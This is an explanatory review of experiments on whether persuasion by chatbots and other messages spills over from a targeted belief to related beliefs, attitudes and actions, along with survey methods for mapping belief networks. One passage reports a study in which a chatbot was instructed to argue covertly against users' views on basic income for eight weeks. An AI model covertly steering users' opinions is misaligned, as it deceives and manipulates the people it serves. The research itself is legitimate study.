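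A related calculation estimates how much of the conversation's effect on later beliefs came through the change in belief about Kirk. The estimates are 0.78 points for the church attack and 1.16 points for the general statements. These are roughly the direct effect multiplied by 12% and 19%, respectively, so they are no more reliable than those percentages.

### Attitudes to Jews

Changing a factual belief about a group might also change how people feel about it. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events.

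Participants described their theory and their evidence for it, and rated how confident they were. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how favourably they saw Jews and other groups. One randomly chosen group then debated the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another talked to the model about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and saw no arguments against it.

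The debate lowered belief in the chosen theory by 13.1 points relative to the conversation about working from home (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7, d = 0.64) and by 9.3 points relative to the bare statement. Favourability towards Jews rose by only 0.95 points relative to the conversation about working from home (−0.59 to 2.49, d = 0.04). Ignoring sign, the spillover ratio is 0.07, or 0.19 using the top of the favourability interval.

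Before the experiment, people who endorsed more of the antisemitic theories tended to see Jews less favourably. Endorsing other conspiracy theories was less strongly linked to unfavourable views of Jews. The beliefs and the attitude therefore showed static constraint, but a large change in a belief produced almost no average change in the attitude.

Favourability rose more among the 266 people who had rated Jews below 50, by 7.33 points (3.49 to 11.2, d = 0.45). They make up 22% of the sample, so their rise alone would lift the overall average by about 1.6 points. The average rose by only 0.95, so everyone else's ratings must have fallen by about 0.8 points on average, which is probably noise. Many believers in an antisemitic theory already said they liked Jews well enough before the debate, and it gave them little reason to change that answer.

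Participants who read only the statement that their belief was dangerous could guess which answers the researchers would welcome. Comparing the debate with this statement is therefore a better test than most of whether participants were trying to please the researchers. Among people who had rated Jews unfavourably, the debate still raised favourability by 6.07 points more than the statement did.

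Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice against Jews. That may well be true, but a conversation that defends Jews against an accusation can also improve a person's opinion of them even if the person still believes the theory. Ratings of other groups would help to identify the cause. If favourability towards groups such as Muslims or Catholics rose just as much, a generally warmer mood would be a more plausible explanation than the loss of a belief about Jews.

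About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Using the persistence analysis, Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the change in belief remained, as did 53% of the change in favourability among those who had been unfavourable. Noise is an even greater worry here because the later rating is of the same thing, which makes k equal to 1 in the formula above. An attitude that had never changed would then give a figure just under 50%.

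A simple comparison of the groups is more informative. The difference in belief in the theories was still significant at follow-up. In the treatment group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and was 70.3 five weeks later. Among participants who were initially unfavourable, the difference in favourability was no longer significant. The sample was small, so the improvement may have lasted without being detected, but there is no good evidence that it did.

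### What researchers measured in political conversations

Chatbot experiments on politics have been much larger, but most can't show spillover because the researchers asked only about the subject of the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated three statements about their assigned issue before and after the conversation. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. This is the largest experiment on AI persuasion, but it can't be used to estimate spillover because the researchers didn't measure any other political attitudes.

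Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, came slightly closer to testing for effects on related beliefs. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss one of 12 topics with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade them, while a control group talked about travel. The topics covered 65 policy proposals, and the changes in opinion resembled those from earlier events where citizens deliberated together. However, each person rated only the proposals within their own topic, so the experiment can't show whether talking about tax changed anyone's mind about voting rules. It might show spillover within a topic, because some topics had seven or eight proposals and a short conversation may have left several of them out. Checking this would mean using the transcripts to separate the proposals that came up from those that didn't.

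Lin and colleagues ran their election experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A model argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the main outcome was which candidate people preferred. Participants also said how likely they were to vote and whom they would vote for. In the United States, the share intending to vote for Kamala Harris was 3.06 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. People's stated likelihood of voting was about 2 points higher when the model argued for the candidate they already supported than when it argued for the opponent. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

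Voting intentions are so close to candidate preference that measuring them shows little about how far persuasion spreads. Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic substances, is better suited to testing for spillover. Lin and colleagues asked people for their views on drug legalisation in general before the conversation. Asking again afterwards would show whether an argument about psychedelics also changes opinions about other drugs.

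Two smaller projects also focused on the belief being discussed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct a misconception about economics, and the study measured whether people still held it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken the political views of 1,968 people. It made them less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. Chatbots might also lower confidence in beliefs they don't target more easily than they raise it, but this is a guess.

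The most useful political evidence on spillover comes from a pilot for a larger experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 4,423 registered voters. For about a week, whenever social media came up, the chatbot told half of them about the mental health benefits of using it and gave the other half a balanced account. The chatbot's instructions did not mention banning children from social media, but the researchers included a question about a ban in a survey that week. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

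| Statement | Effect on agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | −0.18 | −0.26 to −0.11 |
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | −0.19 | −0.26 to −0.11 |
| Social media does more good than harm for mental health | +0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Social media helps people stay connected | +0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Under-16s should be banned from social media | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.03 |

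Someone who becomes less convinced that social media harms the young has a reason to support a ban less. In the pilot, support for a ban fell slightly, by about a quarter as much as beliefs about harm, but the interval includes both zero and a fall more than half as large as the fall in beliefs. Even with 2,922 respondents, the pilot is therefore compatible both with no spillover and with the ratios from the conspiracy experiments. The pilot was not preregistered, and some of the conversations may have mentioned bans.

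### How much there is to spill over outside surveys

In the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot instructed to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used the same chatbot without this instruction, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

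Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot changed attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for one overt conversation. The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up the subject, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw it mention basic income. Even for people who received an argument from it, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

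This limits how much spillover covert persuasion could cause. If an untargeted opinion moved half as much as the target, it would move by 0.017 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 55,000 people per group by the 16/d² rule. After the overt conversation, the same ratio would give an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, which would take about 500 people per group to detect.

The limit may not apply to people who go to a chatbot to argue about something, because their conversations are more like the overt one. The limit also concerns a chatbot that promotes a single cause, whereas one with a general political slant could influence many opinions directly, without spillover between them.

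Velez and colleagues also asked participants about other policies every week, but the paper reports no effects on those answers. Attitudes to AI differed by 0.052 standard deviations between the covert group and the rest, which was not significant (−0.009 to 0.113). This comparison would be a poor test of spillover from basic income, because the chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so any effects on views of AI would partly cancel out.

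### When opinions and actions change separately

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a change of opinion about a petition affects whether a person signs it. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, language models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

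Participants also rated the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, support for the organisation rose by 0.18 standard deviations, slightly more than support for the petition itself (0.15). An appeal to sign a charity's petition is likely to include some praise of the charity, so the ratio of the two effects, which is above 1, may not reflect only spillover to an untargeted subject.

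The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the versions that most increased support for the petitions also produced the most signatures. They found almost no relationship, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These correlations are across versions of the conversation, not individuals, and they are very imprecise because there were so few versions. For the eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

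The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, giving people facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other approaches, but produced about as many signatures as they did. In the second, giving facts was again among the best ways to change opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signatures of the eight strategies, at 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques had the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points.

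Part of the explanation seems to be that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election, where the models mostly changed the preferences of a candidate's opponents and the likelihood of voting among the candidate's supporters. People who already agree with a petition have little room to change their opinion but can still sign it, and people who have only just been persuaded may not care enough to sign.

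Someone who chose among the eight strategies by how much they changed opinions could easily have picked the one that collected the fewest signatures. Few things are as closely tied to an opinion about a petition as the decision to sign it, so if persuasion can change one without a matching change in the other, there is even less reason to assume that it will change a belief about a different subject.

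## Surveys of which beliefs go together

Researchers often use surveys to guess which other beliefs persuasion might affect, because one survey can cover dozens of beliefs. But surveys measure static constraint, meaning how strongly beliefs go together at one point in time, so the guess is good only if those beliefs also change together.

### From correlations to a network

Estimating a belief network starts with the correlation between each pair of answers. This runs from −1, where one answer always falls as the other rises, through 0 to 1, where they rise together perfectly. A correlation between two beliefs can come entirely from a third. Suppose a survey asks 200 people about the Kennedy plot, the Roswell craft and whether they distrust the government, with these results:

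| Group | People | Believe in the Kennedy plot | Believe in the Roswell craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust the government | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Trust the government | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Suppose also that the two beliefs are unrelated within each group, so that half of the distrustful people believe in Roswell whatever they think about Kennedy. Of the 100 people who believe in the Kennedy plot, 80 are distrustful and 20 are trusting. 40 of the distrustful people and 2 of the trusting people also believe in Roswell, which makes 42. Among the 100 who reject the Kennedy plot, 10 distrustful people and 8 trusting people believe in Roswell, which makes 18. Kennedy believers are therefore more than twice as likely as the others to believe in Roswell, and the correlation between the two beliefs is 0.26, but only because Kennedy believers are more often distrustful.

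A partial correlation is what remains of a correlation when a third answer is held fixed. If 1 stands for Kennedy, 2 for Roswell and 3 for distrust, then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²)]

In the example, distrust has a correlation of 0.60 with the Kennedy belief and 0.44 with the Roswell belief. Their product is 0.26, the same as the raw correlation between the two beliefs, so the partial correlation is zero.

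In a longer survey, researchers hold all the other answers fixed at once. They draw each belief as a point and each partial correlation as a link. Chance alone would give almost every pair a small link, so researchers usually remove the weak ones. For example, in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) estimated networks of Americans' beliefs and feelings about presidential candidates. They used regression to predict each answer from all the others, with a penalty that shrinks weak links to zero.

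Researchers then look for the most central beliefs, using several measures of centrality. A belief's strength is the sum of its links, ignoring their signs, while its expected influence is the sum with the signs kept. A belief with links of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 has a strength of 0.9 and an expected influence of 0.1. Closeness measures how short the paths are from a belief to all the others, and betweenness measures how often a belief lies on the shortest path between two others.

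In *Estimating and examining the replicability of belief system networks*, Brandt used survey data from 52,826 people in 31 countries to test how well belief networks replicate. Individual links and expected influence replicated fairly well, but strength, closeness and betweenness were less stable. It would therefore be risky to target a belief in a persuasion experiment just because it had the highest betweenness in one survey.

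### Why a link need not be a cause

Two beliefs can be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because they belong to one of the packages of opinion that Converse described. These packages can be quite arbitrary. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) notes that opinions on gun control and reproductive rights go together although the subjects have nothing obvious in common. Only a causal link predicts that changing one belief will by itself change the other. If the beliefs share a cause, persuasion would also have to change that cause to change the other belief.

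Partial correlations don't show which explanation is right, so a missing link between two beliefs doesn't rule out spillover. In the invented survey, distrust may have led people to believe in both the Kennedy plot and the Roswell craft. Or the Kennedy belief may have come first and made people distrustful, and their distrust then led them to believe in Roswell. The partial correlation between Kennedy and Roswell would be zero in both cases. But in the second case, talking someone out of the Kennedy plot could reduce their distrust and so weaken their belief in Roswell.

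Holding an answer fixed can even create a link between unrelated beliefs. Suppose the Kennedy and Roswell beliefs are unrelated, but each makes people distrust the government. Among equally distrustful people, those who reject the Kennedy plot will then be more likely to believe in Roswell, since something else must have made them distrustful. A network that holds distrust fixed would show a negative link between the two beliefs.

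### Conspiracy beliefs that support one another

The idea that conspiracy beliefs support one another goes back to *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Goertzel, 1994), which reported a telephone survey of 348 New Jersey residents about ten theories. Most of the correlations between beliefs were positive, including some between theories with no obvious connection, such as the Kennedy plot and the Air Force hiding evidence of flying saucers (0.24). Others were much weaker, such as the correlation between flying saucers and a Japanese plot to destroy the American economy (0.03). Goertzel suggested that some people have a "monological" belief system, in which each belief serves as evidence for all the others. Anyone with such a system should be open to spillover, because losing one belief removes some of the evidence for the rest.

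Goertzel's own data also fit a shared cause. The survey measured "anomia", the feeling that life is getting worse for ordinary people and that officials don't care. Anomia correlated at 0.43 with the belief that the government put drugs into inner cities, and equally with the belief that Ronald Reagan and George Bush conspired with Iran to delay the release of American hostages. These two beliefs correlated at 0.29 with each other. By the formula above, holding anomia fixed reduces this to about 0.13.

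Even the remaining 0.13 may be too high. Goertzel's three anomia questions had a reliability of only 0.49, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Holding a noisy measure fixed removes only part of the influence of what it measures. Dividing the product of the two anomia correlations by the reliability, the usual correction for noise, gives 0.38, which is more than enough to account for the 0.29. Belief networks have the same problem, because a link between two beliefs may remain only because the survey measured a third belief badly.

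Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, tested whether conspiracy theories have to support one another for belief in them to go together. They asked British students about theories that can't both be true. Among 137 students, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana faked her own death also tended to believe more strongly that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her (r = 0.25).

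In the second study, 102 students answered questions about Osama bin Laden shortly after American forces killed him in a 2011 raid. Belief that he was still alive correlated at 0.21 with belief that he had died before the raid. Wood and colleagues attributed this to a third belief, that the US government was hiding something about the raid. That belief correlated at about 0.37 and 0.35 with the two theories, which gives a partial correlation between the theories of about 0.09, not significantly different from zero. They concluded that the cover-up belief entirely explained the original correlation. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, which includes the original 0.21.

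If Wood and colleagues are right, spillover should work differently than Goertzel's account suggests. Weakening one conspiracy belief would weaken the others only if it also made the person less inclined to suspect cover-ups. A chatbot that corrected someone's beliefs about the Kennedy assassination but did not reduce that suspicion would have little effect on their belief in a Roswell cover-up.

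### The people who reject both theories

Most people reject most conspiracy theories. If some people firmly reject two contradictory theories about an event and others reject both only mildly, their answers will be positively correlated even if nobody believes either theory. Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this as a simpler explanation of the 2012 result, which many researchers had taken to mean that conspiracy believers readily accept contradictions. Hagen (2018) had already disputed that interpretation in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*.

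Van Prooijen and colleagues ran four studies with 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. They asked people about 28 pairs of contradictory theories and whether they believed the official account of each event. The table gives the average correlations between the contradictory theories.

| Participants | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
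| Those who believed the official account | 0.43 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Those who rejected the official account | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.02 |

Among people who rejected the official account, those who believed a theory in which someone had died were less likely to believe one in which the same person was alive (r = −0.25). There were exceptions on other subjects. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, those who thought it had natural causes were also more likely to think it wasn't happening (r = 0.33).

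The negative correlations are hard to interpret because the groups included only people who rejected the official account. People usually reject an official account because they favour some alternative, so those who doubt one alternative are more likely to favour another, which lowers the correlation. The average ratings avoid this problem. In the British sample, people who rejected the official account of Diana's death gave an average rating of 3.68 out of 5 to the theory that the government killed her, but only 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death, so very few of them can have believed both.

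Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that people who reject every conspiracy theory also inflate the correlations between compatible ones. Participants in the chatbot experiments already believed at least one theory, so a correlation that comes mostly from people who believe none is a poor guide to how the participants' beliefs are connected.

### One general suspicion or several groups of beliefs

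Researchers have also studied whether conspiracy beliefs form a network or all reflect one general suspicion. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* found correlations of 0.11 to 0.63 among beliefs in 11 theories about the pandemic, and a model with one underlying factor accounted for these correlations well. The paper presents this as strong support for a monological system, in which beliefs support each other. However, a single shared cause, such as general suspicion, would produce the same pattern.

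*Why are beliefs in different conspiracy theories positively correlated across individuals?* (Williams, Marques and colleagues, 2022) compared the two explanations using answers from 1,553 Americans. A network model fitted the data better than a single-factor model. This is evidence that one general suspicion isn't the whole explanation, but the beliefs might have several shared causes instead of direct links between them.

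In *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, Enders, Uscinski and colleagues (2021) give some evidence that they do. They asked 2,023 Americans about 20 conspiracy theories and mapped the theories so that similarly rated ones were close together. The map needed two dimensions to represent the distances well. One corresponded to party and ideology, and the other to antisocial traits such as narcissism and acceptance of political violence. Theories also clustered by content, with separate groups for science and medicine, for example.

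If these clusters reflect causal links, talking someone out of believing that vaccine dangers are being hidden should affect their belief about genetically modified food more than their belief about Barack Obama's birth certificate. The 2024 chatbot result can't show this difference because it is an average over a whole list of theories. That average may also depend on which theories were listed, as Enders and colleagues found for the links between conspiracy beliefs and other traits.

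### Following the same people over time

Repeated surveys can at least show which belief changed first. Williams, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Does developing a belief in one conspiracy theory lead a person to...*, surveyed 498 people monthly for seven months and another 978 for thirteen. On average, when people believed in one theory more than their own average in one month, they also believed in the others more than their own average the next month, but the effects were small. Williams told PsyPost, for *new research supports the rabbit hole model of conspiratorial thinking*, that one such belief probably does lead to others, "but only very slightly!"

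Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as upbringing, but not of things that change. Someone who joins a new online group in March might pick up one theory that month and another in April, without the first leading to the second. The result also depends on the statistical model. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* reanalysed the same data with additional models. Some models showed beliefs strengthening one another, some showed them weakening one another, and some showed no effect.

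*A gateway conspiracy?* followed people over a longer interval. Those who believed COVID-19 conspiracy theories were more likely to believe six months later that the 2020 American presidential election involved fraud, and their general belief in conspiracies had tended to rise. The analysis adjusted for other possible causes but, as with anomia, adjusting for a noisy measure of a cause removes only part of that cause's influence.

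### Networks for a population and for one person

Most belief networks describe how beliefs differ between people in a population, but persuasion changes beliefs within one person, and the two patterns may not match. For example, voters who want more spending on welfare may also tend to want more spending on the environment. But a voter who comes to want more welfare spending might want to take the money from the environment budget, so that person's two opinions would move in opposite directions.

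Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, compared how opinions correlate across people with how they correlate within the same people over time, using repeated surveys from the Netherlands and the United States that lasted from six months to ten years. The correlations across people were larger, and some had the opposite sign. Single surveys mostly reflected the differences between people, so a network built from one is likely to exaggerate how much one opinion changes with another and may occasionally get the direction wrong.

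In *Measuring the belief system of a person*, Brandt tried to estimate a separate belief network for each person. He told Grossmann (2022), in *How we connect our political beliefs*, that participants consider 10 or 11 political attitudes in pairs and rate how likely someone who holds one position is to hold the other, which takes 70 to 100 ratings. In one version, participants answer about the average American, and in another they imagine holding the first position themselves. Brandt reports that the two versions give similar results and that people tend to take similar positions on issues they see as connected.

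Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, used this method in four studies with about 2,500 Americans. Political identities, such as being a Republican, tended to be more central than opinions on policies, as in earlier population networks. More central attitudes were also more stable over time. Network theories commonly predict that people with more densely connected networks have more stable attitudes overall, but the results on this were mixed.

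Population and individual networks agree on some broad patterns, but a population network can't show how individuals depart from them. According to Brandt, population networks often have mostly positive links between positions on the same political side, which would push everyone towards consistently liberal or conservative views. Individual networks fairly often mix positive and negative links. This could explain why someone supports both generous welfare and socially conservative policies, and it means the effects of the same argument could spread to different opinions in different people.

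The ratings may not measure the connections that matter for spillover, however. An American can know that opponents of abortion usually oppose gun control even if their own views on the two issues don't influence each other. Brandt accepts that people are probably reporting partly what they have seen in others, but thinks this is not a problem because people learn many of their own connections that way. Even if they do, they won't necessarily revise one opinion when they change another. Testing whether networks can predict where persuasion will spread requires an experiment, and Brandt has also run one.

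In one newer method of studying connections between beliefs, described in *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task*, participants judge similarities and differences among three concepts at a time. Another, the *Visual Network tool*, uses a language model to interview people about their beliefs and summarise what they say. Participants then draw a network showing which statements support or conflict with each other. In a study of beliefs about eating meat, people drew reasonably consistent networks when they repeated the exercise.

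People come closer to giving a reason when they draw a supporting link than when they rate how often two opinions occur together, so these links may predict spillover better. But people can give reasons that have little to do with why they hold a belief. Someone who says they eat meat because they need the protein may keep eating it after a chatbot convinces them that they don't need the protein.

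## Experiments on beliefs linked by logic or cause

To test whether people who give up one belief will also give up another, researchers can pick two beliefs with a known connection, argue about one and measure both. They can't learn this just by asking people which of their beliefs support one another. Psychologists were running such experiments long before chatbots existed. Choosing the pair in advance also guards against the common mistake of measuring many untargeted beliefs and reporting whichever one happened to move.

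### Premises and conclusions

William McGuire, whose scattered syllogisms Converse described, also used syllogisms to study persuasion. In *Cognitive Consistency and Attitude Change* (1960), McGuire gave students a long list of statements and asked how probable each one was. The list contained sets of two premises and a conclusion, spread out so that the connection wasn't obvious. One set went roughly like this:

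- The health authority will ban any recreation that seriously endangers health.
- Pollution is making it seriously dangerous to swim at the local beaches.
- The health authority will ban swimming at the local beaches.

In a later session, the students read messages that argued for a premise, such as the one about pollution, without mentioning the conclusion. They rated the statements again immediately afterward and a week later. Belief in the conclusion rose along with belief in the premise, but by less than logic required.

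How much belief in the conclusion should change when one premise becomes more believable depends on belief in the other premise. Suppose a student thinks it 80% likely that the authority would ban any dangerous recreation, and a message raises their belief in the pollution premise from 50% to 70%. If the two premises are independent and pollution is the only possible reason for a ban, the student's belief in the ban should rise by 80% of 20 points, or 16 points. If it rises by only 8 points, the student has made half of the required change. The spillover ratio is then 0.4, but a consistent student would have a ratio of 0.8, so a ratio below 1 does not by itself show inconsistency.

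McGuire attributed the shortfall to inertia, meaning that a belief the message doesn't mention changes less at first and then catches up as people absorb the message's implications. A week later, belief in the conclusions was indeed closer to the level that belief in the premises implied. But this gap can also shrink without any further inference, if belief in the premise fades and belief in the conclusion stays the same. A spillover ratio can rise over time for the same reason, so it's important to report both effects and not just the ratio.

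The experiment's design favored spillover, because each conclusion followed from two short premises and the students had rated all three statements before reading any message. McGuire had found that rating the statements is enough to make people's answers more consistent, so the effect of a message has to be measured against syllogisms that no message addressed. Outside the laboratory, people seldom see the premises and conclusion laid out before an argument starts, so they would probably adjust the conclusion even less.

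### An attitude that moved when the target didn't

In McGuire's experiments, the target belief changed more than the untargeted one, but in *Indirect Minority Influence* (Alvaro and Crano, 1997), only the untargeted one changed. Students read a message against allowing gay people to serve in the military, which they were told came from a small minority of students at their own university. Their attitudes to gay people in the military did not change, but they became less favourable to gun control, which the message had not mentioned. Alvaro and Crano had chosen gun control because students' attitudes on the two issues were correlated, even though the students saw no connection between them.

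Crano's explanation is called the leniency contract. People want to stay on good terms with members of their own group, so they give a dissenting minority a fair hearing and don't argue back much. In return, they don't expect to have to change their minds on the issue. But a strong argument that nobody has rebutted still puts pressure on related attitudes, and one of these may change. Crano also predicts a delayed effect, in which the change in the related attitude later causes the original one to change too. A minority from outside the group doesn't get this leniency, so it should not have this influence.

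This spillover is odd, because it is hard to see how a belief that hasn't changed could change another. The message may have affected the students' views on gun control without first changing the target attitude, perhaps by making them feel more conservative. That would not be dynamic constraint as Coppock and Green define it. Alternatively, the target attitude may have changed without the change appearing in the students' ratings.

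Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, favour the second kind of explanation. They suggest that people hold back from agreeing with a deviant minority on questions obviously related to its appeal because they don't want to side with it. On less direct questions, people don't realise that their answers could put them on the minority's side, so they have no reason to hold back. Embarrassment in front of others can't fully explain this, because majorities had more influence than minorities even on direct answers given in private. People may not want to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees with that minority.

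Either way, anyone who measured only attitudes to gay people in the military would have concluded that the message had no influence. The spillover ratio doesn't help either, because it is unstable when the target barely changes.

The result needs a large preregistered replication before anyone relies heavily on it. It is also unclear how far it applies to chatbots. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot changed the target belief a great deal and the others much less, the reverse of what Alvaro and Crano found. But people might respond differently to a chatbot if agreeing with it meant siding with a group they disliked.

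### A network of beliefs about vaccines

A syllogism connects three statements, but most beliefs are connected to more than two others. In *Articulating lay theories through graphical models*, Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018) tried to map the beliefs that affect whether parents vaccinate their children, to work out which belief an educational message should address.

In one study, researchers surveyed 1,130 Americans about 14 beliefs, ranging from broad outlooks, such as a preference for natural things, to specific claims, such as that vaccines contain toxic additives, and finally the intention to vaccinate. A computer program searched for the set of arrows between beliefs that best accounted for the answers. The arrows have a direction, unlike the links in most networks built from surveys, so the network can be used to predict what should happen when a message changes one belief.

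The prediction comes from multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the results. Powell and colleagues had hoped to encourage vaccination by correcting the belief that a baby's immune system has a limited capacity, but this belief had a correlation of only −0.097 with the intention to vaccinate. The network suggests that the correlation is weak because the belief is linked to two others with opposite effects. People who think the immune system is easily overwhelmed tend to think that vaccines strain it, which discourages vaccination, but also that childhood diseases are severe, which encourages it.

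Some invented numbers show how the two paths can cancel out:

| Path from "limited capacity" to intention to vaccinate | Calculation | Effect per point |
|---|---|---|
| Through strain on the immune system and the danger of vaccines | 0.5 × 0.5 × −0.4 | −0.10 |
| Through the severity of childhood diseases | 0.3 × 0.3 | +0.09 |
| Both paths together | −0.10 + 0.09 | −0.01 |

With these numbers, a message that lowered belief in limited capacity by 10 points would raise the intention to vaccinate by a tenth of a point. A researcher who measured only that intention would find no spillover, although several intermediate beliefs had changed. Powell and colleagues point out that the message might also work on people who, for other reasons, already think measles is deadly and backfire on people who don't.

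### How much the network's accuracy shows

Powell and colleagues set aside 226 of the participants when building the network. For each of these people, they then used 13 of the beliefs to predict the fourteenth. The predicted and actual answers had a correlation of 0.825, so the network accounted for 68% of the variation.

The overall figure overstates how well the network distinguishes between people. The correlations for the 14 separate beliefs ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 and averaged about 0.68. Squaring each correlation and averaging the results gives about 49% of the variation explained. The overall figure is higher, probably because nearly everyone agrees with some of the statements and disagrees with others, and predicting those shared answers raises it.

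More importantly, this tests how well some of a person's answers predict the others at one time, not how the others change after a message changes one of them. Three of the network's arrows could point either way without affecting how well it fits the survey data, so Powell and colleagues chose their directions arbitrarily. The choice makes little difference when predicting people's answers, but a great deal when predicting the effects of persuasion. Reducing medical scepticism should also reduce trust in parents' own expertise if an arrow runs from the scepticism to the trust, but should have no effect on the trust if the arrow runs the other way.

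Powell and colleagues assumed many of the other directions of influence by letting broad beliefs affect specific ones but not the reverse. This restriction hardly changed the model's fit, which they took as a sign that it did not conflict with the data. But such a small change in fit also means that the data give little positive reason to believe the restriction.

The assumption matters for conspiracy theories because it rules out one possible explanation of the chatbot results, that no longer believing in the Kennedy plot makes someone less suspicious in general. A network whose arrows run only from general beliefs to specific ones would predict that changing a specific belief has no effect on general suspicion, however well the network fitted the survey.

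### Testing the network's predictions

Powell, Weisman and Markman later tested predictions about how beliefs change in five studies with 3,196 people, published in 2023. According to a summary in Weisman and Gibson (2025), *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines*, the network explained how people revised their beliefs after educational messages and after outside events, including the 2019 measles outbreaks. It also led to a new message that improved attitudes to vaccines.

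This is better evidence than the 68%, because beliefs actually changed. It suggests that a network built from a survey can help predict spillover when the beliefs all concern one decision and the researchers have thought about how they are connected. It doesn't show that a network of unrelated conspiracy theories would predict spillover as well. The success of a new message is also weaker support than it looks, because the message may have worked because it was well written or because it addressed the right belief. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare it with an equally persuasive message about a belief that is unimportant in the network.

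A network can score well overall by correctly predicting a large change in the target belief and almost none in distant ones, even if it predicts spillover poorly. A stricter test would score only beliefs the message didn't discuss, and check whether the network's predictions are more accurate than assuming that none of those beliefs change.

The idea of changing a belief through related beliefs is older than the network. *Countering antivaccination attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015) compared a message about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella with a correction of the claim that vaccines cause autism. Only the message about disease made people more favourable to vaccines. Powell's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a preregistered replication whose title reports the same improvement.

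If the improvement came through beliefs about disease, it is spillover from one belief to another, and it was larger than the effect of challenging attitudes to vaccines directly. But the message also included short warnings about the importance of vaccinating children, so it partly targeted those attitudes, and some of the effect may have come from the warnings.

A map of beliefs about one subject may not apply to a similar subject. When Weisman and Gibson used the same method to study COVID vaccines, with answers from 1,524 American parents, beliefs about how dangerous the disease is for children played only a small part. In their simulations, the best way to increase support for vaccinating children was to persuade parents that the vaccines work. They haven't yet tested this with real messages, and the directions of six of the network's 32 arrows were arbitrary. Parents may also not distinguish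 much between "the vaccine works" and "the vaccine benefits the community", two of the beliefs with the strongest predicted effects, in which case a change in both would be closer to a single change measured twice.

### From a belief to an intention

Some experiments on vaccination allow a rough comparison between effects on a belief and effects on related intentions. In *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, researchers told a random group of Czech adults what doctors thought of the vaccines. Two weeks later, this group's estimate of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's, and its estimate of the share who wanted to be vaccinated was 6 points higher. The share of the group who intended to get vaccinated themselves was about 3 points higher.

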